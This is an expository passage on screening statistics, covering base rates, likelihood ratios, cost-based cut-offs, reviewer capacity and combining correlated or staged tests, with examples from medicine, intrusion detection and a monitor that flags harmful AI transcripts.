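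The width of the harmful curve matters most among the highest scores. With d = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 18 if the two curves are equally wide and 68 if the harmful curve is 1.4 times as wide as the harmless one. If the harmful curve is a quarter narrower, raising the cut-off lowers the likelihood ratio, from 3.9 at a false-positive rate of 1% to 2.7 at 0.1%, because the most extreme scores come disproportionately from harmless cases.

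### Why a strong risk factor is usually a poor screening test

Medical researchers more often mistake a strong association for a good test than overlook a good detector because its correlation is low. Wald, Hackshaw and Frost (1999), in *When can a risk factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?*, argue that a risk factor must be "very strongly associated with a disorder" to be worth using for screening. They think researchers would propose fewer needless tests if more understood this, and give serum cholesterol as an example. High cholesterol helps cause heart disease, but many people who develop heart disease have ordinary levels, and many with high levels never develop it.

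The two-curve model shows how strong the association must be. Researchers often compare the odds of disease in the top and bottom fifths of a risk factor, with the fifths set by its distribution in unaffected people. An odds ratio of 3 between those fifths corresponds to a separation of only 0.4, and a cut-off with a 5% false-positive rate would then find 11% of cases. To find half the cases at that false-positive rate, the odds in the top fifth would have to be about 120 times those in the bottom fifth. The odds ratio can make a weak test look strong because it leaves out the middle three fifths. At a separation of 0.4, more than half of the cases fall in those fifths, with scores similar to those of many unaffected people. Wald and his colleagues later put a Risk-Screening Converter online to translate odds ratios into detection rates.

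Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, make the same argument for a marker that is either present or absent. Its odds ratio compares the odds of a positive result in harmful and harmless cases:

odds ratio = [sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] × [(1 − false-positive rate)/false-positive rate]

Epidemiologists regard an odds ratio of 3 as strong, and Pepe and colleagues cite estrogen replacement therapy as a risk factor of about that size for endometrial cancer. But a marker with an odds ratio of 3 finds only 25% of cases if it flags 10% of healthy people, and it must flag almost 60% of healthy people to find 80% of cases. The monitor in the running example has an odds ratio of 66, even though its performance is not outstanding.

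The odds ratio for a continuous score depends on the size of the step it describes. Pepe and colleagues use a step of two standard deviations, so a separation of d gives an odds ratio of e^(2d). An odds ratio of 16 then means a separation of 1.39, and they find that such a marker still misses over 40% of cases at a 10% false-positive rate. Other papers use a step of one standard deviation, which gives an odds ratio of e^d. An odds ratio of 3 therefore means a separation of 0.55 if the step is two standard deviations and 1.1 if it is one.

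Two tests can have the same odds ratio but differ in usefulness. Pepe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a marker that detects 97% of cases in men with a 6% false-positive rate, and 94% of cases in women with a 3% false-positive rate. The odds ratio is about 507 for both sexes. But the likelihood ratio is 16 for men and 31 for women, so when the disease is rare, a positive result is nearly twice as likely to be correct for a woman.

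The frequency of the marker also limits sensitivity and precision. Khoury, Newill and Chase (1985), in *Epidemiologic evaluation of screening for risk factors*, worked out how, with genetic screening as their main case. They found that even a very large relative risk (the risk in people with the marker divided by the risk in people without it) does not guarantee that either will be high. The share of people correctly flagged equals both precision times the flagged share and sensitivity times the base rate. Precision therefore can't exceed 10% if the marker is ten times as common as the disease, and sensitivity can't exceed 10% if the marker is one-tenth as common.

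Suppose a marker multiplies the risk of a disease by 100, and 1 in 1,000 people has the disease. If 10% of people carry the marker, screening for it finds 92% of cases with a precision of 0.9%. If 1% carry it, screening finds 50% of cases with a precision of 5%. If 0.01% carry it, precision rises to 10%, but screening finds only 1% of cases.

*Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) applied the two-curve model to 926 scores that add up many small genetic influences on a disease. At a 5% false-positive rate, the median score detected 11% of those who later fell ill. For coronary artery disease, the separation was 0.48 and the detection rate was 12%, which fell to 3% when the false-positive rate was reduced to 1%. The researchers, who include Wald, conclude that the scores perform poorly and that strong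 claims about their effect on healthcare are exaggerated.

### When a weak factor still justifies a cheap action

Detection rates measure how much of a disease a test finds. A weak test may find little of it and still identify people who would benefit from a treatment, especially if the treatment is cheap and safe. The decision to treat the flagged group depends on precision and on what the treatment does to each person. It does more good than harm when:

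precision/(1 − precision) > harm of acting on a harmless case / benefit of acting on a harmful one

In an example from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, early detection of a disease adds 0.5 years of life and a false alarm takes away 0.05 years. Acting on a flag therefore breaks even when there is one true case for every 10 false alarms, a precision of about 9%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector with d = 2 has a precision of 12%, which is above the break-even point, while one with d = 1 has a precision of 1.8%, which is below it.

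A much cheaper action would lower the break-even point but would not necessarily make a weak score useful. It is better to treat everyone and skip the screening if the break-even precision is below the base rate, and to treat no one if it is above the precision of the flags. The score changes the decision only when the break-even point lies between the base rate and the flags' precision. That range is 0.1% to 12% for the detector with d = 2 and 0.1% to 0.36% for d = 0.4, so a very weak score is useful only for actions whose break-even point falls in a narrow range.

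The genetic score for coronary artery disease is such a case. At age 50, the ten-year risk is about 5%, but it is about 11% for people flagged at a 5% false-positive rate. Hingorani and colleagues consider guidelines that recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, at a ten-year risk of 10%. The flagged group as a whole meets this threshold, but the average 50-year-old does not. If statins reduce risk by a fifth, as Hingorani and colleagues assume, treating about 45 flagged people would prevent one case. But the flagged group contains only 12% of future cases, so treating everyone in it would prevent about 2.4% of all cases.

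Doctors already act on scores that would look poor as diagnostic tests. Hingorani and colleagues reanalysed a study that predicted heart disease and stroke from ordinary risk factors. In a population of 100,000, the model flagged 26,722 people for statins. This group included 60% of those who would have a heart attack or stroke and 24% of those who would not, which implies a separation of about 1. Only 18% of the people flagged would have had an event. Treating everyone flagged would prevent 957 events, or one for every 28 people.

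The cost of measurement also matters. Most of those risk factors are cheap to collect, and doctors often know them already. Adding genetic scores to the model would prevent 17 more events, but preventing each one would require genotyping about 5,900 people.

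## How base rates, costs and review capacity set the cut-off

Whether to act on a flag depends on its precision, which people estimate badly because they overlook how rare the harm is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Overlooking the base rate also affects the choice of a cut-off.

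### When a valid test makes more errors than no test

A test can be valid, meaning that harmful cases tend to score higher, and still increase the number of mistakes. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) compared psychological tests with decisions made from the base rate alone ("antecedent probability" is an older name for the base rate). When an outcome is rare, a clinician can be right about nearly everyone by predicting that nobody will have it, so a test reduces errors only if it is right even more often.

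Suppose a questionnaire flags 60% of the patients who will relapse and 10% of those who will not. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients will relapse, it catches 30, misses 20 and wrongly flags 95, for a total of 115 errors. Flagging nobody would result in only 50 errors. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients will relapse, the questionnaire results in 160 errors, compared with 200 from flagging nobody.

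Flagging nobody misses every harmful case, so its error rate is the base rate, p. A test removes some of those misses and adds false flags. It reduces the total only if:

p × sensitivity > (1 − p) × false-positive rate

The left side is the share of all cases that are true flags, and the right side is the share that are false flags. A test therefore makes fewer errors than flagging nobody only when more than half of its flags are true. The questionnaire meets this standard when more than one patient in seven will relapse. The monitor in the running example fails it, making 10,059 errors where flagging nobody would make 100.

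Counting errors this way treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad, which they seldom are. In the first clinic, the questionnaire prevents 30 misses but adds 95 false flags, so it is worth using if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false flag. That is easily true if a relapse is dangerous and a flag leads only to an extra appointment. The monitor prevents 40 misses but adds 9,999 false flags, so a miss would have to be about 250 times as bad to justify using it.

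### How precision falls as harm becomes rarer

The next table keeps the monitor's sensitivity at 40% and its false-positive rate at 1%, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | True flags per million cases | False flags per million cases | Precision | Likelihood ratio needed for half the flags to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 9,900 | 29% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% | 999 |
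| 0.01% | 40 | 9,999 | 0.4% | 9,999 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule in odds form. If half the flags are true, the odds after a flag are 1. The odds before it are p/(1 − p), so the likelihood ratio must be:

(1 − p)/p

The monitor's likelihood ratio is 40, so its precision reaches 50% only when at least 1 case in 41 is harmful. Axelsson's medical test has a likelihood ratio of 99, so its precision is exactly 50% when the base rate is 1%.

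Better sensitivity alone can't raise precision enough. Even if the monitor caught every harmful transcript, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 40 to 100, and its precision at a base rate of 0.01% would be about 1%. To reach 50% precision with a sensitivity of 40%, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.004%. Raising the cut-off would achieve that rate but also lower sensitivity, to about 3% in the two-curve model, and precision would reach only 7%.

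### One security officer and a million records a day

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users and one security officer, who has other duties. Each day the site produces about 1,000,000 log records and has perhaps two attempted intrusions. Based on earlier data, he assumed that each intrusion affects about ten records, so he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

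For half the alarms to be genuine, the likelihood ratio must be about 50,000. With one false alarm per 100,000 events, two thirds of the alarms are genuine if detection is perfect, and 58% are genuine at a more realistic detection rate of 70%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of the alarms are genuine. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector's performance is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and much less by how well it recognizes intrusions.

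One person could probably check three or four alarms a day at almost any precision, but Axelsson insisted that half be genuine. He believed that an officer who kept finding nothing would lose trust in the alarms and learn to ignore them, even with time to investigate them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false.

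Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be genuine. A few came close to the requirement, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. However, the detectors in that evaluation caught far fewer attacks of unfamiliar kinds, and export restrictions prevented him from checking the data. He left open whether any detector would meet the requirement in real use.

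He assumed both the base rate and the size of an event. The size matters because the number of false alarms depends on the unit to which the false-positive rate applies. If the same rate of 1 in 100,000 applied to single records, the site would have ten false alarms a day instead of one, for the same two intrusions.

A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, notes that responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

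### The cost rule

The choice becomes clearer once the two kinds of error have prices. Let q be the chance that a flagged case is harmful. Acting on a harmless case costs C_fp, and failing to act on a harmful one costs C_fn. The average cost of acting is then (1 − q) × C_fp, and the average cost of doing nothing is q × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when:

q > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

This is the earlier break-even rule for treatment, rewritten as a probability. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in Meehl and Rosen's comparison. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1%. C_fn should include only the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm.

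Suppose a reviewer quickly reads each transcript the monitor flags. Reading a harmless transcript costs $10 of the reviewer's time, and catching a harmful one prevents $10,000 of damage. The threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, and the monitor's precision of 0.4% is well above it. Reviewing the 9,999 false flags costs about $100,000, and catching the 40 harmful transcripts prevents $400,000 of damage.

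If a flag instead gets the user's account suspended automatically, and each suspension of an innocent user does $1,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 9.1%, far above 0.4%. The suspensions would do about $10 million of harm to prevent the same $400,000 of damage. They would break even only if each harmful transcript did about $250,000 of preventable damage.

These prices are invented, and some harms are hard to price. An employer who dismisses an honest employee after a failed polygraph test, for example, does that person an injustice as well as financial harm. But the comparison between actions doesn't depend on exact figures. At a precision of 0.4%, an action is justified only if a miss costs at least 250 times as much as taking that action on a false flag. Spending a few minutes reading a case can meet that condition, but punishing someone rarely will. Punishment can wait for the review,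 which serves as a second test.

### From the flagged group to the cut-off

Precision is an average over all the flagged cases. Cases just above the cut-off are less likely to be harmful than those far above it, so a group can satisfy the cost rule even though some of its members don't. In the two-curve model, the monitor's flags average a 0.4% chance of harm, but a transcript at the cut-off has only about a 0.14% chance. An action that is worth taking only when the chance of harm is above 0.2% would be justified for the group as a whole but wasteful for its lowest scorers.

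The best cut-off is the score at which the chance of harm equals the cost threshold. The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) derives this by minimizing the total cost of errors per case:

p × (1 − sensitivity) × C_fn + (1 − p) × false-positive rate × C_fp

Lowering the cut-off slightly adds some false flags and removes some misses. The total is smallest when the two changes cancel, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is:

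(1 − p) × C_fp / (p × C_fn)

The slope of the ROC curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of a case with exactly the score at that point. As harm becomes rarer, the required slope rises, so the best cut-off moves up.

The Council's worked example is the disease discussed earlier, for which a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of people have it, the required slope is 0.90, and the best cut-off on the Council's curve has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 17%. If only 1% have it, the required slope is 9.9, and the best cut-off has a sensitivity of 42% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In both populations, a person exactly at the cut-off has a 9% chance of disease, which is the break-even point. Precision among everyone flagged is about 34% in the first population and 30% in the second.

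In the two-curve model, the best cut-off is d/2 + ln(K)/d standard deviations above the average harmless score, where K is the required slope and d is the separation. With the review costs above, K is about 10 for the monitor, which puts the cut-off at 2.15 instead of 2.33. The monitor would then catch 47 of the 100 harmful transcripts and produce about 15,900 false flags. If harm were ten times rarer, the best cut-off would be 3.26, and the monitor would catch only about 12% of the harmful transcripts. The screener should accept that loss, because lowering the cut-off to catch more would add more in review costs than it saved.

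### When reviewers are the limit

Many organizations instead set the cut-off by review capacity, flagging as many of the highest-scoring cases as their fixed number of reviewers can read.

If the reviewers can read only 1,000 of the million transcripts, the cut-off in the two-curve model is about 3.09. They would find about 15 harmful transcripts, a precision of 1.5%. Under the cost rule, they would read about 16,000. The next transcript below the capacity cut-off has about a 0.7% chance of being harmful, so reading it would prevent about $70 of damage on average for $10 of work, which is a reason to hire more reviewers.

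Under the cost rule, the number of flags rises and falls with the base rate of harm. With a fixed capacity, reviewers read the same number of cases regardless of the base rate. They leave many worthwhile cases unread during a surge of harm, and in a quiet period some of their reading may cost more than it saves. Fixed capacity makes the workload predictable and requires no estimate of costs. But a screener who uses it should still check the chance of harm at the cut-off, since capacity alone doesn't show whether the last cases were worth reading.

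*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines whether public programmes that look for people in the greatest need should spend money on more reviewers or on a better score. It uses the bivariate normal model behind the Taylor-Russell tables. The paper measures prediction by R², which here is the square of the latent correlation, and success by sensitivity, the share of the neediest people who are screened. Its *prediction-access ratio* divides the gain in sensitivity from a small increase in capacity by the gain from an equal increase in R². When the ratio is above 1, the extra capacity raises sensitivity more.

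They prove that the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3% to 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than the target group. Most such programmes operate under these conditions. When capacity is very small compared with the target group, the ratio becomes very large. Better prediction helps most when the existing score is almost worthless, or when it is almost perfect and capacity matches the target group.

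Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found similar results in German employment records. They trained a model on jobseekers' histories to predict how long each would stay unemployed. Its R² was 0.15, typical of predictions about people's lives. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Screening 10% of jobseekers found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three quarters of them, the employment service would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, 25 percentage points more than the share it was looking for. A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper did only slightly worse than the complex model.

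These results don't carry over directly to rare harms. The proof covers target groups of at least 3%, and it compares one percentage point of capacity with one percentage point of R². For a monitor that reads a million transcripts, one percentage point of capacity is 10,000 reviews. The choice between adding capacity and improving prediction should depend on the price of each, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out. If the target is the most harmful 0.1% of cases and the latent correlation is 0.2, flagging the top 0.1% of scores finds 0.7% of the target. Flagging ten times as many finds 4.6%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 without adding reviews finds 5.4%, though a gain that large may be impossible.

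They also leave false flags out of their measure of success, because they assume that offering help to someone who doesn't need it does no harm. That is reasonable for an appointment with an employment adviser. Where false flags matter, a better score has the further advantage of raising precision. In the example just given, the higher correlation raises precision from 0.7% to 5.4%, while the tenfold increase in reviews lowers it to about 0.5%.

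### How many chances to match produce false flags

Any of these methods can go wrong if the screener underestimates the false-positive rate. This is easy to do when a rule gives each case many chances to match. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks every resident of a city against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having visited a particular place. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

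The system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.005 probability of matching each one. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular attributes is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵, but there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person matches five attributes on average, and the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Under that model, the chance of at least 15 matches is 0.0226%, so the system flags about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people.

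If the system doubles its attributes to 2,000 and keeps the threshold at 15, innocent people match ten on average and about 83,500 of them are flagged. The threshold would have to rise to 24 to bring the number flagged back below 226. The same calculation applies to people who are watched more closely. Someone with a 1% chance of matching each of the original 1,000 attributes, perhaps because they live near many of the listed places, is about 370 times as likely to be falsely flagged as someone with a 0.5% chance.

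Whether the 226 false alerts are a failure of the system, as Pollanen treats them, depends on what the alerts are for. The false-positive rate of 0.0226% is less than a fortieth of the monitor's. If the city also had ten real criminals and the system flagged all of them, about 4% of its flags would be true, which is poor grounds for an arrest but may be a good reason to check a file. The more general danger is that an investigator quotes the odds against 15 particular matches as though they applied to any 15. Assuming that attributes are independent is also generous, since a person's movements and purchases tend to go together. Developers face a related problem when a monitor checks every step of a long AI run, because each step is another chance for a false flag.

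### Why results on balanced test sets mislead

Developers often test detectors on sets in which half the cases are harmful, and rank them by accuracy or by *F1*. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Precision measured on a balanced set is precision at a base rate of 50%. Accuracy on that set gives a 1% false-positive rate and a 1% miss rate the same weight, although in practice harmless cases may outnumber harmful ones by thousands to one.

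Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, give an example in which this reverses a ranking. They built an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images and compared it with its best single member on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. Each made 106 errors, an accuracy of 94.7%, and the ensemble had a slightly higher F1 (0.948 against 0.944). But the ensemble made 66 false positives and 40 misses, while the single detector made 7 false positives and 99 misses.

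| | Ensemble | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| False-positive rate | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| F1 when half the images are generated | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| Precision when 1% are generated | 12.8% | 56.5% |
| Precision when 0.1% are generated | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| F1 when 1% are generated | 0.23 | 0.69 |

If 1% of images are generated, the ensemble makes about 657 errors in 10,000 images and the single detector makes 79. Flagging nothing would result in 100 errors, so by Meehl and Rosen's standard the ensemble is worse than no detector at this base rate.

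Singh and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for both detectors, and a higher one would have reduced the ensemble's false positives. They also found that the real and generated faces had different JPEG compression settings, which a detector could use to tell them apart without recognizing generated images. The detectors' error rates may therefore not hold for other images, although the base rate would affect precision in the same way for any two detectors with these error rates.

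Despite the reversal, the ensemble is still better than the single detector for some purposes. In 10,000 images of which 1% are generated, it catches about 6 more generated images than the single detector but wrongly flags about 584 more real ones. At these cut-offs, the ensemble is the better choice only if missing a generated image is at least 99 times as bad as flagging a real one.

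## Combining weak measures and screening in stages

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a screener needs a better score, and combining several weak measures can produce one. How much this helps depends largely on whether the measures go wrong on the same cases.

### How separation grows as measures are added

Suppose a screener has k measures, and each separates harmful from harmless cases by d standard deviations in the two-curve model. A case's *error* on a measure is the difference between its score and the average for its group. Averaging the k scores leaves the distance between the groups unchanged, but high errors on some measures cancel low errors on others. If the errors are independent, averaging shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of √k, so the combined separation is:

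D = d × √k

Averaging sixteen measures that each have a separation of 0.5 therefore gives one score with a separation of 2.0. At a 5% false-positive rate, each measure alone catches 13% of harmful cases, and the average catches 64%.

If some measures are stronger than others, they should count for more. With independent errors, the best weights are proportional to the separations, and the squares of the separations add up:

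D² = d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²

*Combining several screening tests* proves more generally that the best combined score is the probability of disease given all the measures. No other combination has a higher sensitivity at any false-positive rate. When the errors are independent, the screener can calculate this probability with Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds of disease by each measure's likelihood ratio.

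*The efficacy of combining several risk factors as a screening test* (Wald, Morris and Rish, 2005) uses this model to estimate how many ordinary risk factors would make a good test for heart disease. It assumes independent factors that each detect 15% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, which is roughly how serum cholesterol and blood pressure perform. Three such factors detect 28% of cases, five detect 39%, and detecting about 80% would take 15 or 20. The formula gives a similar number. A detection rate of 15% corresponds to a separation of 0.61 and one of 80% to a separation of 2.49, so the number needed is (2.49/0.61)², or about 17. If each factor detected only 10% of cases, the number would be 47. The paper calls the approach impractical because the known risk factors are too few and too weak.

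### What correlated errors do to the total

Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes independence. If every pair of measures has errors with a correlation of c, the variance of the average error is (1 + (k − 1)c)/k, which shrinks towards c instead of zero as k grows. The combined separation is then:

D = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

However many measures the screener adds, it can never exceed d/√c. The next table applies the formula to measures with a separation of 0.5.

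| Correlation of errors | Separation, 4 measures | Separation, 16 measures | Limit for any number | Sensitivity of 16 measures at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | none | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 17% |

Sixteen measures with a correlation of 0.3 between them perform worse than four independent ones. For risk factors as strong as cholesterol, a correlation of just 0.06 limits the separation that any number of them can give to the level needed for 80% detection. At higher correlations, no number of such factors would be enough.

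Neuroscientists found the same limit in brain recordings. According to *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, a single neuron often detects a faint stimulus about as well as the whole animal does, which is puzzling if the brain can pool many neurons. One explanation is that the neurons' noise is correlated, so pooling cancels little of it.

The fraction under the square root, k/(1 + (k − 1)c), is the *effective number* of independent measures. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it for nine language models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same average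 correlation could never raise the number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the correlation may come from items on which people disagree, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer.

Choosing models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from two different companies. When three leading models from different companies chose the better of two responses, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim,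 *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026).

Their results also show that a higher effective number doesn't always make a better panel. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The enlarged panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly better than the 90.0% for the six leading models but worse than the 93.3% for the three from different companies. The effective number measures the judges' independence but not their strength, and a majority vote gives a weak judge as much weight as a strong one. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy, but this barely improved on a simple majority.

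The formula assumes equally strong measures. When their strengths differ, correlation can help. A measure unrelated to harm can still improve a score if it is correlated with the score's errors, because the screener can use it to subtract part of those errors. For example, a monitor might tend to give long transcripts high scores even though length is unrelated to harm. If length has a correlation of 0.6 with the monitor's errors, correcting for length raises the separation by 25%.

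The formula above is the right one for a screener who knows how well each measure separates the groups by itself. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* reports simulations that seem to contradict the formula, with the AUC of a two-predictor model rising from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between the predictors rose from −0.2 to 0.4. Those simulations held fixed each predictor's odds ratio after adjustment for the other, so a higher correlation made each predictor stronger on its own.

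### When one measure is much stronger than the rest

When the errors of two measures are independent, the squares of their separations add, so a weak measure contributes little to a strong one. Adding a measure with a separation of 0.5 to one with a separation of 2.0 raises the combined separation only to 2.06. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the weaker measure contributes nothing.

Age dominates in this way for heart disease and stroke. Wald, Simmonds and Morris (2011), in *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone*, compared two ways of choosing people for preventive drugs. One is to treat everyone above a certain age. The other is to use the Framingham risk equations, which combine age with sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol.

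They simulated 500,000 people aged 0 to 89, with the ages and sexes of the population of England and Wales, and gave each person risk factors that matched a national health survey. For each of the next ten years, they randomly determined whether each person had a first heart attack or stroke, using the Framingham estimate as the probability.

| | Age alone | Framingham every five years | Framingham every year |
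|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ages 0–89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| AUC, ages 40–89 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| False-positive rate at 65% sensitivity, ages 0–89 | 12% | 9% | 7% |

Treating everyone from the age of 55 would reach 86% of first cardiovascular events, with a false-positive rate of 24%. Using Framingham assessments every five years to decide whom to treat would also reach 86%, with a false-positive rate of 21%. At illustrative prices of £150 for an assessment and £200 for a year of treatment, each extra year of life free of cardiovascular disease would cost about £2,000 with age alone and £2,200 with the assessments.

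The other risk factors can be informative even though they raise the AUC only slightly. If the two-curve model held, raising the AUC from 0.89 to 0.91 would mean increasing the separation from 1.73 to 1.90. That would take an additional independent measure with a separation of about 0.77, which is larger than the separation for cholesterol alone.

The headline comparison favours age because it includes children and young adults, whom any method would recognize as low-risk. Among people aged 40 to 89, the only ones a programme would invite, the other factors add noticeably more. But the design also favours the Framingham screening, because the same equations generated the events and predicted them, which made its risk estimates more accurate than any real programme's would be. Wald and his co-authors found that their results for age closely matched the recorded incidence of disease, but they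 didn't check the Framingham screening this way, and they say that data from a real group of patients should confirm the estimates.

Real data from other diseases show similarly small gains. *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* multiplied the likelihood ratios of a smell test and a questionnaire about sleep, whose results were almost uncorrelated. The AUC rose from 0.967 to 0.971. The false-positive rate fell from 3.6% to 3.0% at 80% sensitivity but rose from 6.4% to 6.7% at 90%. In *Systematic Evaluation of Candidate Blood Markers for Detecting Ovarian Cancer*, the best single marker found 70% of cancers at a 2% false-positive rate and the best pair found 72%, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer*, adding a marker called hK2 to the standard PSA blood test lowered the false-positive rate at 90% sensitivity from 2.1%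 to 1.2%. This gain looks more useful, but the confidence intervals, 0.4% to 7.8% and 0.2% to 4.7%, overlap almost completely.

With several yes-or-no tests, flagging a case when any test is positive raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, while requiring every test to be positive lowers both. *Screening for Dementia in Older Adults* applied both rules to four short tests. Flagging on any positive result caught 99.55% of people with dementia but produced the most false positives. Requiring all four to be positive cut the false-positive rate to about 6% but missed many more cases. *Risk factor screening to identify women requiring oral glucose tolerance testing* found that "any positive" rules using between one and four risk factors for diabetes in pregnancy all fell on roughly the same ROC curve. The longer lists found more cases only because they sent more women for the test,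 and a screener could have done the same by lowering the cut-off on a shorter list.

### A cheap test followed by a costlier one

A combined score requires every measure on every case. Staged screening costs less because it gives every case the cheap test and gives the more expensive test only to the cases that the cheap one flags.

In the running example, the monitor flags 40 harmful transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose a slower test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% is then run on those 10,039 transcripts, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. It flags 32 of the harmful transcripts and about 200 of the harmless ones, which raises precision from 0.4% to about 14%. Each test has a likelihood ratio of 40, so by the odds form of Bayes' rule, a transcript flagged by both has 1,600 times its original odds of being harmful.

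The second test discards eight harmful transcripts along with the false flags, which lowers overall sensitivity from 40% to 32%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged transcripts. At the earlier figures of $10 to read a harmless transcript and $10,000 of damage prevented for each harmful one found, the second test saves about $98,000 of reading but fails to prevent $80,000 of damage, so it is worth using only if it costs less than about $1.80 per transcript. If a flag led directly to a suspended account, at a cost of $1,000 for each innocent user, the same test would prevent about $9.8 million of harm.

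A screener who plans a second stage can use a looser first cut-off. In the two-curve model, a monitor that flags 10% of harmless transcripts catches 79% of harmful ones. Tightening the second test to a false-positive rate of 0.2% brings the false flags back to about 200, but the two stages now find 40 harmful transcripts instead of 32. This requires running the second test about 100,000 times instead of 10,000. If the screener ran the second test on all million transcripts and combined both scores into one, they would find about 51 harmful transcripts with the same 200 false flags. Separate cut-offs find fewer because either test can reject a case alone, even when the other gives it an extremely high score. Using the first score again in the second decision recovers part of this loss without any extra testing.

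### When both tests make the same mistakes

All of these gains depend on the second test's errors being independent of the monitor's. If the second test relies on the same misleading features, it will confirm many of the monitor's false flags. In the next table, the tests and cut-offs stay the same and only the correlation between the tests' errors changes.

| Correlation of errors | Harmful transcripts flagged by both | Harmless transcripts flagged by both | Precision |
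|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 200 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 35 | about 950 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 37 | about 2,050 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 40 | about 5,400 | 0.7% |

Correlation between the monitor and the second test slightly raises the number of harmful transcripts flagged by both, but it has a far larger effect on the number of false flags they share. At a correlation of 0.5, the second test flags about 20% of the harmless transcripts that the monitor flagged, compared with only 2% of harmless transcripts chosen at random. A validation study that tested it on random transcripts would therefore greatly overestimate its value as a second stage, so it should be validated on transcripts the monitor has flagged.

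Mistakes shared between stages have undermined staged systems in practice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a cheap classifier that marks written work against a list of criteria. Language models that do the same job cost between 29 and 325 times as much. A natural two-stage design accepts Jev's verdict when Jev is confident and sends the rest to a language model. Screening sends the flagged cases forward instead, but shared mistakes weaken both designs.

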